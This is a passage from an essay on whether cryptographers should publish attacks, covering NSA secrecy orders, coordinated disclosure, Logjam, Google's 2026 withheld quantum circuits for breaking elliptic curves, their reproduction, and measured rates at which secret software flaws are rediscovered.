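While DES was new, the US government also tried to restrain open research on cryptography. Most of the disputed work concerned new ways to encrypt, but the government's reasons also applied to research on attacks. Wallerstein (1982) writes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the government feared foreign governments might adopt ciphers that NSA could not easily break, discover that their own ciphers were weak, or learn something that helped them break American ones.

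The second fear reverses the usual argument for publication. An agency that reads other countries' messages is an attacker, so it loses when a published weakness prompts those countries to improve their defences. Diffie had used this reasoning in 1974 to conclude that NSA would not want a strong national standard. Anyone who asks such an agency whether a result is safe to publish has to allow for its interest in weak defences.

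In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers planned for one of its symposiums could lead to prosecution under arms-export law. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

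The Patent Office went further in 1978 and issued two secrecy orders. One barred George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, from disclosing the principles of his encryption device to anyone except federal agents. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disobeyed. The other order covered an inexpensive voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and two other Seattle engineers planned to sell.

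NSA staff disagreed about whether to impose a secrecy order on the scrambler, according to an internal history that a reader quotes in the comments on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*. The research and communications-security staff opposed an order, and one senior official wrote that it was too late because so many similar systems were already public. The operations staff thought the invention was dangerous. Inman decided to "err on the side of national security". Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government lifted Davida's in June and Nicolai's in October.

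Inman warned again in 1979 that unrestrained public discussion of cryptology would seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence and protect its own secrets. In the summer of 1980 he wrote to the National Science Foundation about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, and warned that open publication of the likely results would harm national security. The foundation funded both men anyway. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classification and to withhold it for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to those terms and negotiated others. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to NSA when it sent them to colleagues for comment.

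The American Council on Education set up a nine-member group in 1980 to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. It proposed that authors could voluntarily send a manuscript to NSA when they sent it to a journal. NSA could ask for changes or a delay and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for a second opinion, and could still publish regardless of the committee's opinion. Davida was the only member to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory.

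By 1982 NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. That is a lot for a voluntary scheme in a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. NSA objected to two of the papers and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. It is harder to say how much harm the scheme prevented. Few papers may have been sensitive, or researchers may not have sent in the most sensitive ones. NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through, because journals were reviewing manuscripts at the same time.

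Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the arrangement, since few are so small or have one agency with the expertise to judge every paper. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes Inman as later saying that, in hindsight, he would have taken more interest in how quickly the researchers could make their ciphers available.

### From full disclosure to deadlines

People in software security also argued over whether to publish flaws. Some opposed any disclosure because a published flaw shows attackers how to exploit it. Others wanted full disclosure so that users could protect themselves and software makers would have a reason to fix their products. Babbush and Neven (2026) retell this history in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* to explain why Google withheld its circuits in 2026. They say the debate has converged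 on compromises such as coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software maker first and the public after a delay.

Some researchers set a strict deadline, often 90 days, and publish when it passes, whether or not the maker has finished the fix. Without a deadline, a maker could keep asking for more time. Google's Project Zero and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University both work with deadlines. There is also an international standard for disclosing vulnerabilities. Adleman's 60-day clause was similar, but the government could have prolonged his silence by classifying the work, which a software company can't do.

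### Logjam

In 2015 Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues published *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, which reported a software flaw that browser makers could patch and estimated the cost of exploiting a problem they could not. The flaw, Logjam, affected Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line using a large prime number. The prime is public, and many servers used the same few. Most of the computation in an attack depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that part once and then break individual connections with little further computation.

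The researchers spent about a week on preparation for one 512-bit prime, and could then break each connection that used it in about a minute. They also found a way to trick many servers into using primes that short. Browser makers could stop this with an update that rejected short primes.

The researchers then estimated the cost for 1,024-bit primes, which were in common use. They calculated that special hardware costing a few hundred million dollars could do the preparation for one prime in a year. A large intelligence agency could afford that, though few criminals could. Breaking one prime would let the agency read traffic to about 18% of popular secure websites, and breaking a second would expose about two-thirds of the servers for a common type of private network.

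Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues argued that leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having already done this. If they were right, the attacker best able to use the estimate learned little from it, but server operators learned that they needed longer keys or elliptic curves. The operators had to make that change themselves because browser makers could not make it for them with a patch.

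### Heninger's argument and the 90-day problem

After Webster and colleagues published their estimate for RSA-2048, Aaronson wondered on Facebook whether researchers should still publish such work openly. Friends of his on the engineering side of quantum computing had raised the same concern. In early 2026, Nadia Heninger, one of the cryptographers who wrote the Logjam paper, told him that cryptographers had discussed the question for decades and strongly favoured open publication after a waiting period, often of 90 days. The stakes would be unusually high for a full break of RSA-2048, but she thought the same basic principles applied. Aaronson was largely persuaded, and concluded that groups with further improvements should probably publish and that cryptographers would defend them for it.

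Custom alone would be a weak reason to publish attack-cost estimates, but the history of DES supports the practice. Officials with access to secret information had reasons to make DES look stronger than it was. Outsiders could contradict those officials because the outsiders had published their estimates and could check and improve each other's designs. If NSA had decided which estimates to release, Congress might have had only the official testimony to rely on.

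The waiting period is the weaker part of Heninger's argument. Ninety days is useful when one company can write a patch and send it to its users in that time, but nobody can do that for RSA. If the migration lasts until 2035, a 90-day delay in early 2026 would have covered less than 3% of the time defenders need, and nearly every vulnerable system would still have been vulnerable on the day of publication.

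In 1977, critics of DES warned that users would find the standard hard to change. The NSA used the slow pace of replacement as an argument for secrecy. According to Wallerstein, the agency was working in 1982 on equipment that would stay in use until 2030, and some of its older machines dated from soon after the Second World War. The agency feared that published research on newer designs would shorten the time the old machines could be used.

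If researchers delayed publication for as long as migration takes, they would have to keep a result secret for about ten years while rival groups worked on the same question, and the organisations that most needed a warning would not get one. Cryptographers can also reply that defenders can migrate at any time before someone builds the machine, which may take much longer than 90 days. Diffie and Hellman published their figure 21 years before EFF built its own machine, which would have been ample time to replace DES if officials had started promptly.

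This reply becomes less convincing as quantum computers improve. Suppose that in 2031, four years before the migration ends, a group finds a way to break RSA-2048 on an existing machine. Publishing after 90 days would leave defenders exposed for most of those four years, and coordinated disclosure has no rule for how much longer the group should wait.

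## Can researchers publish the cost and withhold the method?

In March 2026, a Google team took a different approach by immediately publishing an estimate of the computing resources an attack would need while keeping the method secret. Babbush and colleagues had found a quantum attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needed fewer resources than earlier ones. They wrote that it was now "prudent to stop publishing details of improved quantum cryptanalysis", meaning research on breaking encryption with quantum computers. They backed their estimate with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a claim is true without revealing why. About two months later, a researcher in France published circuits that matched theirs, and one of the Google authors decided that the secrecy had been a mistake.

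### An attack on cryptocurrencies

Bitcoin and Ethereum use the same elliptic curve to authorise payments. The owner signs a payment with a private key, and everyone else checks the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who could calculate the private key from the public one could spend the owner's coins. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but a blockchain, the shared ledger that records a cryptocurrency's payments, usually offers no way to do so.

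Babbush and colleagues reported two circuits for calculating the private key. One needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimated that either would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits if engineers could scale up the kind of chip Google already makes. The earlier design they used for comparison needed about 9 million.

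At 15 microseconds per gate, the attack's 70 million gates would take about 18 minutes to run. Half of the calculation is the same for every victim, so an attacker could do that half in advance and would need only about nine minutes once a public key appeared. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so an attacker with such a machine could sometimes work out the key and redirect the money before the ledger recorded the original payment. Slower machines, such as those made of trapped atoms, could probably attack only coins whose public keys have been visible for days or years. Those still include more than 1.7 million bitcoins held at an early type of address that exposes the public key.

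### Why Google withheld the circuits

Google's researchers had published their circuits for attacking RSA in full. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls finding the improvement for elliptic curves about a year earlier. He expected to publish it the same way, but people questioned whether he should. He thought it unlikely but possible (a chance between 10% and 50%) that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer would exist within years. If one did arrive that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their encryption, and published circuits could help attackers more than defenders. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and Gidney admits he was easy to persuade because he had always wanted to publish one.

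Babbush and colleagues also rejected saying nothing, because people who overestimate the resources an attack requires believe they have a safety margin and put off the migration. Cryptocurrencies have little room for delay, since their users have to agree on a change before anyone can make it.

Google defended withholding the circuits as an extension of coordinated disclosure. Security researchers often extend the usual embargo when a flaw is in hardware or a technical standard, and elliptic curves are at least as hard to replace. The comparison is reasonable, and Google's case is stronger because users can replace the curve without seeing the circuits. But an embargo on a hardware flaw can end once the manufacturer has a fix, and nobody can say when the last vulnerable blockchain will have replaced its elliptic curves.

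The team also feared that an unsupported estimate would undermine confidence in cryptocurrencies, so they did not want to ask readers to take the figure on trust. They pointed out that quantum computers do not threaten some things, such as the mining process that secures Bitcoin's ledger. They declared that none of them had bet against any cryptocurrency, although some of them owned cryptocurrency and they reserved the right to trade in future. One of them, Justin Drake, works at the Ethereum Foundation.

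Google announced the result on 31 March after consulting the US government. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to disclose their results in the same way.

### How the proof works

Mathematicians in the 1500s sometimes challenged rivals to duels, where they could prove that they knew how to solve a type of equation without explaining their method. Aaronson mentions this precedent in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* and says he had never before seen anyone announce a new mathematical result through a zero-knowledge proof.

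Google's proof covers point addition, the part of the attack that combines two points on the curve to give a third. The attack repeats this operation 28 times, and these repetitions account for nearly all the computing resources it needs. Ordinary computers cannot simulate most large quantum circuits, but they can simulate the kind Google used for point addition, which made it possible to test the circuits before anyone has a machine to run them on. The proof has five steps.

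1. The researchers feed their secret circuit into a program that anyone can read. The program computes the circuit's hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the circuit, and publishes it.
2. The program uses the circuit itself as the seed for a random-number generator, which produces 9,024 test inputs. Any change to the circuit changes the tests, so the researchers can't simply choose inputs that they know it will handle.
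3. The program simulates the circuit on every input and stops with an error if an answer is wrong.
4. It counts the qubits, the Toffoli gates and the total operations, and stops if any count exceeds the published limit. For the circuit with fewer gates, the limits are 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations.
5. All of this happens inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that records each step of a computation and condenses the record into a short proof that the program ran to the end. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

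As a simpler example, suppose the program multiplied two secret numbers and published the product, 12. A reader could confirm from the proof that the product was 12 without learning whether the numbers were 3 and 4 or 2 and 6.

The number of tests limits how bad the secret circuit could be. If it gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 random tests would be at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^−130. That chance is too small for anyone to find a bad circuit that passes by trial and error. The circuit doesn't have to be perfect, because errors in 1% of the superposition make the attack fail at most 1% of the time.

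Readers can then work out how many Toffoli gates the whole attack needs. Each of the 28 point additions needs about 0.2 million extra gates to fit it into the larger calculation. In the circuit with fewer gates, each addition itself takes 2.1 million, so the total is 28 × (2.1 + 0.2) million, or about 64 million, which is within the 70 million that Google claimed.

One reader of Aaronson's blog objected that the published hash might belong to a different circuit from the one tested. Gidney and the physicist Alex Meiburg replied in the comments that the program computes the hash from the same circuit it tests, and the reader accepted this. The hash proves nothing by itself, but if Google ever releases the circuit, anyone will be able to use the hash to check that it is the one from March 2026.

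### What the proof does not establish

If the software works as intended, the proof establishes that Google had a circuit for point addition within the stated limits, and that the circuit gives the correct result for at least 99% of inputs. It does not establish the figure of 500,000 physical qubits, which also depends on assumptions about error rates and chip layout. Babbush and colleagues state these assumptions in the paper, so readers can judge them in the usual way. Readers also have to accept the step from one point addition to the whole attack, although this follows methods that other researchers had already published.

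The team acknowledged that the wording of their proof revealed two general features of their approach, but both were common in earlier work. They also noted the irony that the proof system relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge a proof.

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof it had forged without a quantum computer, which it describes in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. The proof listed a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, but the circuit actually had about 6 million Toffoli gates. It also broke the rule that quantum operations must be reversible, so it could not have run on a quantum computer. Google's original checking software accepted the proof because mistakes in the program let the company hide gates from the counter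 and use operations that the program should have rejected.

Google corrected the program, and Trail of Bits says Google's scientific claims are unaffected. The forgery is still a serious objection to relying on such proofs. Until Google fixed the mistakes, its proof could not distinguish a real circuit from a fake one, so readers who believed the estimate were relying on Google's reputation. Someone malicious could have used the same mistakes to announce a false breakthrough and cause the panic that Google wanted to prevent.

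The company concludes that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust. Instead of trusting experts on quantum computing, readers have to trust the programming language, the compiler, the proof system and the people who understand them. The company found the mistakes only because Google had released a well-documented simulator and clear instructions, so Google had to be very open about the rest of its work to make the secret part credible.

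### The circuits become public

On 1 June Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, published a full design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). The design needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. He also released his code, so others can test the circuits. He declined to discuss Google's arguments for secrecy at length, saying only that he was following earlier researchers who meant their results to be fully reproducible.

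His paper removed most of the remaining doubt about Google's estimate. In *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, the security consultant Ivezic (2026) argues that the paper gave defenders a figure they could check for themselves, which they had needed in March. Ivezic sells advice on post-quantum migration, so he has an interest in the subject, but he is right that the open circuits are better evidence than the proof, because they don't depend on the software that Trail of Bits had fooled.

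An open contest then reduced the required computing resources much further. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) describes how more than 100 contributors used AI agents, programs that can write, run and revise code with limited supervision, to help them work on circuits for the same operation. An automatic checker scored each submission by multiplying its number of qubits by its average number of Toffoli gates. The contest published the accepted circuits so that anyone could build on them. The score fell from 10.75 billion at the start to just under 1.5 billion on 26 July, half of Google's best figure, and later to 1.26 billion.

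| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) | Qubits × gates (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.70 | 3.17 |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.10 | 2.99 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 | 2.85 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.86 | 2.70 |
| ECDSA.Fail, best score on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| ECDSA.Fail, the July circuit adapted to the full attack | 1,162 | 1.68 | 1.96 |
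| ECDSA.Fail, later record | 1,321 | 0.95 | 1.26 |

Long and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a simple ranking. The contest supplies one of the two points as an ordinary known number, but in the full attack that point is in superposition. Their version of the July circuit that can handle superposition needed 11 more qubits and about 30% more Toffoli gates. Its qubit count multiplied by its Toffoli count is about 35% below Google's figure instead of 50%, and that comparison is inexact because the two teams count resources differently. The score also ignores error correction and how many gates can run at once. Nobody in the contest had assembled and tested a complete attack.

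The contest's checker has a weakness that Google's proof shares to some extent. The checker derives its 9,024 tests from the circuit, so a contestant can get a different set of tests by making a meaningless change to the circuit. By doing this repeatedly, the contestant can find a set on which the circuit uses fewer gates, or one that misses the inputs on which the circuit fails. A circuit that is wrong for one input in a thousand would pass about once in 8,300 attempts, and a computer can easily make that many. This kind of search was the main change in 19 of the 400 scored submissions that Long and colleagues classified. Passing every test is therefore not evidence that a circuit is perfect. The weakness doesn't undermine Google's claim, though, because a circuit with so few errors is still right for more than 99% of inputs.

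It is also unclear how much the AI agents contributed. They were good at making and testing many small changes, and people working with an agent developed the new approach behind the later record. People chose the goals and found most of the useful ideas in earlier papers. The contest had no comparison group, so it cannot show how far people would have got without agents.

Supporters of secrecy could reasonably cite the contest as evidence. Within eight weeks of Schrottenloher's paper, contestants working publicly halved Google's figure for the main component of the attack, and one of their largest gains came from an approach he had adapted to elliptic curves. If anyone builds a suitable machine, attackers will benefit from that work. Long and colleagues reply that their circuits are not a usable attack, and that open results help people assess the risk and migrate in time. Drake, who co-authored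 Google's March paper, helped organise the contest, and Gidney commented on drafts of the paper about it.

### Gidney's post-mortem

Gidney published his account on the same day as Schrottenloher's paper and congratulated him. He had not expected the secret to last the year. Circuits for different purposes share the same basic parts, so an improvement to one usually improves others. In October 2025, some of the same Google researchers had published a paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm. It explained a new technique that also reduced the resources needed to attack elliptic curves. Schrottenloher worked out the rest from their earlier papers, as they knew any careful reader could.

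Gidney thinks the secret would have come out fairly soon even without those clues, partly because secrecy attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. His example was a public challenge on point addition, presumably ECDSA.Fail, which he said was a direct consequence of Google's paper. He may be right about the contest, but attention is a less convincing explanation of how the secret came out, because Schrottenloher was already an expert on exactly this problem and had co-written an earlier paper on it. Even if Google had published the circuits, a headline about breaking Bitcoin in nine minutes would have attracted plenty of attention.

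Like Bostrom, Gidney thinks that people find a solution more easily once they know that one exists. He recalls George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open statistics problems because he mistook them for homework. A published cost already gives rivals this hint, and a zero-knowledge proof strengthens it by assuring them that they are not wasting their time.

His remaining objection is that publishing a proof reveals who holds the secret. A criminal or a government could then threaten that person into revealing it, a tactic security experts call rubber-hose cryptanalysis. The danger is small today because nobody can use the circuits yet. Gidney writes that once quantum computers can break encryption, it would be "idiotic" to announce that you alone know an attack that needs far fewer resources. An author can avoid this danger by publishing the whole method or by telling nobody about it.

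He concluded that the proof had negligible benefits and many drawbacks, and wrote, "We should just publish openly." His opinion deserves weight because he designed the circuits and had enjoyed publishing the proof. But he is only one of nine authors, and whether the benefits were negligible depends on what Google hoped to gain. The proof let the team publish a credible estimate in March while withholding the circuits, but other people obtained equivalent circuits too soon for the withholding to matter.

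### Open publication on the same day

Cain and colleagues openly published their estimate of 10,000 atomic qubits on the day of Google's announcement. Their figure for elliptic curves builds on Google's new circuits. Engineers mainly need the numbers of logical qubits and gates to work out how large a machine has to be, and Google had published those numbers.

The two papers involved slightly different choices. Google withheld a circuit, the set of instructions for one operation in an attack, and Babbush and Neven said they wanted to avoid "providing a roadmap for bad actors". In Caltech's announcement, Cain and colleagues presented their result as "a clear road map to building a quantum computer". Such a machine could also do useful work in chemistry and other sciences, so keeping its design secret would harm the public more than keeping one circuit secret. But the machine is what attackers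 lack most, so if the aim is to delay the first attack, it is odd to guard the circuit while others publish plans for the machine.

Commercial interests could explain both decisions. The Quantum Insider's *Oratomic Launches to Build Utility-scale Quantum Computers* (2026) carried the company's launch press release, which featured the new estimate most prominently. A start-up that wants to attract investors and engineers has good reason to show its design. Some readers of Aaronson's blog suspected that Google was protecting intellectual property or seeking publicity. Gidney's account does not support the suspicion about intellectual property, since he had wanted to publish the circuits and praised the person who matched them.

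Google hoped that other teams would copy its approach, but Schrottenloher, a French academic who thought that results should be reproducible, did not. Withholding a method works only if everyone who finds it does the same, and Google could control only its own circuits.

Babbush and colleagues write that Aaronson "oscillated" between total non-disclosure, in a 2025 blog post, and full transparency, in his February 2026 post on RSA-2048. His conversation with Heninger had largely persuaded him of the case for transparency by then. When he heard of Google's decision in March, he thought of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a chain reaction would need and did not publish the answer.

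Aaronson reports that the experts he most respects in cryptography and security strongly rejected the comparison. They told him that they had decades of experience with such decisions and that he should publish. If that frightened people who still relied on vulnerable encryption, they said, perhaps those people needed to be frightened. He did not say whether they had convinced him. But on 1 April he doubted that Google's secrecy would help much, because other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew that one existed. Schrottenloher found such a circuit two months later.

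### Did the idea fail, or only this attempt?

Google had already published the most important clue in a paper about a different algorithm, with no obvious connection to breaking codes. More careful planning for secrecy from the start could have avoided this, but the team would have had to guess in advance which results might later help an attacker. To protect a single attack, it would also have had to hold back progress in other parts of quantum computing.

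At least two other groups were also close. Schrottenloher and two colleagues had already published a design for the same attack with only 1,100 logical qubits, although it needed more than 100 billion gates. Trail of Bits mentions a paper by Luo, Yang and colleagues, which appeared a few days after Google's and offered another way to save qubits. Someone would probably have matched Google's result within a few years even without the clues. The two months are weak evidence of how long a better-kept secret would last, because Schrottenloher had the clues.

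For a software flaw with a 90-day deadline, two months of secrecy would cover two-thirds of the wait, and proof that the flaw is real might persuade the company to start fixing it. But Google needed its secret to last until somebody had a machine that could run the circuits or until the migration was complete, and both are probably years away. The early reproduction has not yet harmed anyone because no machine can run the circuits yet.

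In the earlier exposure-window example, also publishing the method brought the defence forward by another 0.2 years and saved an attacker up to 0.4 years, so withholding it was worthwhile if r was below 0.5. Suppose a zero-knowledge proof provides most of the benefit of checking, so that releasing the method brings the defence forward by only 0.05 years. Withholding it is then worthwhile if r is below 0.875.

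These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a reliable proof makes secrecy sensible in many more cases, though not when rediscovery is almost certain, as seems true of Google's circuits. The forgery suggests that a proof helps less than its designers expect, at least until outsiders have examined the software. Publishing a credible cost also probably raises r, for the reasons Gidney and Aaronson give.

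Partial disclosure could still work for a result that few people can find, if its cost gives little hint of the method and the method has to stay secret for only months. Even then, the researchers would need a plan to release the details. Trail of Bits points out that some defenders rely on technical details, and that other researchers can improve on published work more easily. The recommendation in its own field is to disclose everything 30 days after a patch becomes available.

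Quantum attacks may never meet these conditions. While no suitable machine exists, a circuit has to stay secret for years before its secrecy protects anyone. Once a machine exists, a few months of secrecy could be very valuable, but attackers would learn from the published cost that a more efficient method exists and whom they could threaten to get it.

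## How long does a withheld result stay secret?

Google's circuits stayed secret for two months. The best measurements of how long other withheld results stay secret come from software security, where governments that keep flaws secret to use for spying need to know how likely others are to find them. Two research teams published rates of rediscovery in 2017, and their first figures differed by a factor of about three.

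### Flaws kept for private use

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, covers 207 exploits, which are working tools that take advantage of software flaws. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group that supplies governments, among others. Ablon and Bogart kept the group anonymous. Another 20 to 30 exploits were too sensitive to include.

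*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND, 2017) models an owner who checks a collection of exploits once a year and discards any whose flaw has become public. In the median year, outsiders had found and disclosed 5.76% of the collection. With a check every 90 days, the median was 0.87%. Over the full 14 years, the share disclosed was about 40%.

For the 127 exploits with suitable records, Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long each flaw would last before someone else made it public. A quarter would last less than about 18 months and half less than about five years, with an average of 6.9 years. At 5.76% a year, a quarter would become public only after almost five years, and half after almost twelve. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13.5% of the remaining secret flaws become public each year.

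Part of the gap comes from what each figure includes. The yearly figure covers the whole collection, including flaws that programmers removed by accident while rewriting code and flaws whose status nobody knew. The lifetime estimate leaves those out, so it is probably the better guide to how soon someone will find a flaw that is still there.

Both figures could still be too low. According to The Intercept (2017), Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that the RAND study counted only public discoveries. The data therefore omit cases where a rival government or a criminal finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is the kind of rediscovery that worries critics of secret stockpiles. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that public discoveries are a weak substitute for data on what adversaries hold, but they had no such data.

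### Flaws reported to software makers

*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris at Harvard, measured how often two different parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker. According to the security news site Naked Security, the first version, published in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws and found a rate of 15% to 20% a year.

Herr and Schneier explained two mistakes in that version a few days later, in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017). First, they had relied on the "duplicate" labels in the database for Google's Chrome browser, but many of those duplicates came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting a flaw twice. Second, they had suggested that up to a third of the previously unknown flaws that attackers were caught using each year might be rediscoveries of flaws held by the US government. They withdrew this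 claim because nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws it keeps.

The revised version of October 2017 covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, and gives an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%. The table shows what each rate would imply over three years. If a flaw has probability p of being rediscovered each year, the chance of rediscovery within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the RAND figure of 5.76%, the three-year chance is 1 − 0.9424³, or about 16%.

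| Flaws studied | Number | Rediscovery rate | Implied over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, yearly median | 207 | 5.76% | 16% |
| *Taking Stock*, July version | over 4,300 | 15–20% | 39–49% |
| *Taking Stock*, October version | 2,679 | 12.7% | 33% |
| Chrome only | 1,798 | 10.8% | 29% |
| Firefox only | 472 | 14.0% | 36% |
| Android only | 352 | 21.9% | 52% |
| OpenSSL only | 57 | 3.5% | 10% |

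The three-year figures for the Harvard data are only an illustration, because the researchers could observe rediscovery only between the first report of a flaw and the release of its patch, which might be a week for some projects. People rarely report a flaw after that, so the measured rates are too low. On the other hand, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. If people find the easy flaws first, the remaining ones should stay secret longer than a constant yearly rate implies.

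### Why the rates differ

The RAND exploits came from specialists who had chosen flaws they could use in real operations. Such specialists may use different methods from people who report flaws to software makers, and so find different flaws. Automatic testing, for example, often finds different flaws from those an expert finds by reading the code. The Harvard researchers counted any serious flaw that outsiders or the maker's own staff had reported, including many that automatic tools had found. The duplicate rate also varies with severity. At Bugcrowd, a company that pays people to find flaws for its clients, it was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next level down.

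Poor records partly explain the low rediscovery figure for OpenSSL, an encryption library used by much of the web. Its best-known flaw, Heartbleed, went unnoticed for three years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the count omits this rediscovery.

Some of the duplicates may not be independent, because researchers follow each other's work and several discoveries in one program encourage others to search it. The figures therefore partly measure how quickly people follow a lead rather than how quickly they find a secret nobody has hinted at.

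If a team wanted to keep an improved quantum attack secret for nine years, until the planned migration ends in 2035, the chance of rediscovery in that time would be roughly 41% at the RAND rate of 5.76% a year and 71% at the revised Harvard rate. Both are below the 80% at which publication starts to help in the late case of the exposure-window model, so on these numbers the team should stay silent. But the true rate could be lower, because far fewer people search for quantum algorithms than for browser flaws, or higher, because they know each other's papers well.

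Withholding only the working exploit gains much less time. The private group in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into an exploit, and nearly a third of the exploits took a week or less. Once a flaw is public, keeping the exploit secret might delay a team of that skill by about three weeks, and would delay less skilled attackers for longer.

### Two secrets from the 1970s

*The Coming CRQC Blackout* (Ivezic, 2026; CRQC stands for "cryptographically relevant quantum computer") describes two much longer secrets. The first belonged to GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. James Ellis had the idea of public-key encryption there around 1970. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks devised the scheme now called RSA, and soon afterwards Malcolm Williamson worked out a version of Diffie–Hellman key exchange. GCHQ kept all of this classified until December 1997,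 a month after Ellis died.

GCHQ's method stayed secret for only about four of the 24 years that Ivezic counts. Diffie and Hellman published their key exchange in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had RSA by 1977. For the remaining twenty years, GCHQ was hiding only the fact that it had been first. After the late 1970s, its secrecy could no longer stop other countries from using public-key encryption.

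Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for more than a decade. IBM researchers discovered it in 1974 while they were designing DES. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. In a weak cipher, those patterns reveal information about the key. IBM strengthened DES against the attack and, at the NSA's request, told nobody else. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered the method independently in the late 1980s, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that the company had known about it.

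The method stayed out of public research for about 15 years, even though DES, the cipher strengthened against it, was public the whole time. The secrecy protected DES but probably left other ciphers weaker, because their designers did not know to test for the attack.

In both cases, someone else may have had the idea earlier. Another intelligence agency, for example, could have found differential cryptanalysis in 1980 and kept it secret too. The known cases are also a biased sample, because historians can study only the secrets that eventually came out.

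### Secrets that people know exist

A withheld result can come out much sooner if the researchers announce that they have it. In 2017, researchers reported a flaw in RSA keys generated by chips from the German company Infineon, but held back the details of the attack. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange worked them out within days (less than a week, according to a reader's comment on Aaronson's blog). The attack needed only ordinary computers, so anyone who had the details could use them immediately.

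People who search for flaws professionally told Ablon and Bogart that an experienced exploit developer can often find a flaw after hearing only that a particular piece of code contains one. Many therefore avoid discussing a discovery, even hypothetically, for fear that others will rush to search the same code.

Other things besides an announcement can shorten the time a result stays secret. GCHQ announced nothing, but academics reached the same results within a few years because they had started working on the same problem. Rediscovery is also more likely when more people are capable of it. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers in 1982, but by 2017 a great many people understood RSA well enough to look for a flaw in Infineon's keys. Published work on related problems also makes rediscovery easier, as it did when Schrottenloher matched Google's circuits.

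These cases are too few to measure each influence separately, particularly since all of them applied to Infineon's flaw. But the IBM case suggests that announcing that an attack exists matters a great deal. Nobody had told the cryptographers studying DES in the 1980s that there was an attack to find, and they took until the end of the decade to find it, even though the open field was growing quickly.

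The number of people who already know the secret probably matters too. The private group in the RAND study had bought nine of its exploits from outside researchers. The flaws behind seven of them became public, compared with about 40% for the whole collection, and those seven lasted an average of only 1.4 years. Nine is a very small sample, and Ablon and Bogart do not know why these flaws came out. Still, a buyer can't be sure that the seller will keep quiet or that the flaw was hard to find.

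### Will AI make rediscovery more common?

Both studies use data from before 2018, so they can't show whether today's AI systems have raised the rates, but they do give a reason to expect it. The Harvard researchers counted a rediscovery even when both parties had used the same automatic testing tool, because attackers can run a widely available tool as easily as defenders can. Similarly, if thousands of people ask the same AI model to search the same program for flaws, many will probably get the same answers. Attackers and defenders who now find different flaws because they use different methods could then start finding the same ones.

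In cryptography, the closest evidence from 2026 is the ECDSA.Fail contest. Its contestants and their AI agents started from published circuits, so the contest does not measure how quickly an AI system would find an undisclosed result. The claim that AI is raising rediscovery rates is a plausible inference, but no measured rate supports it yet.

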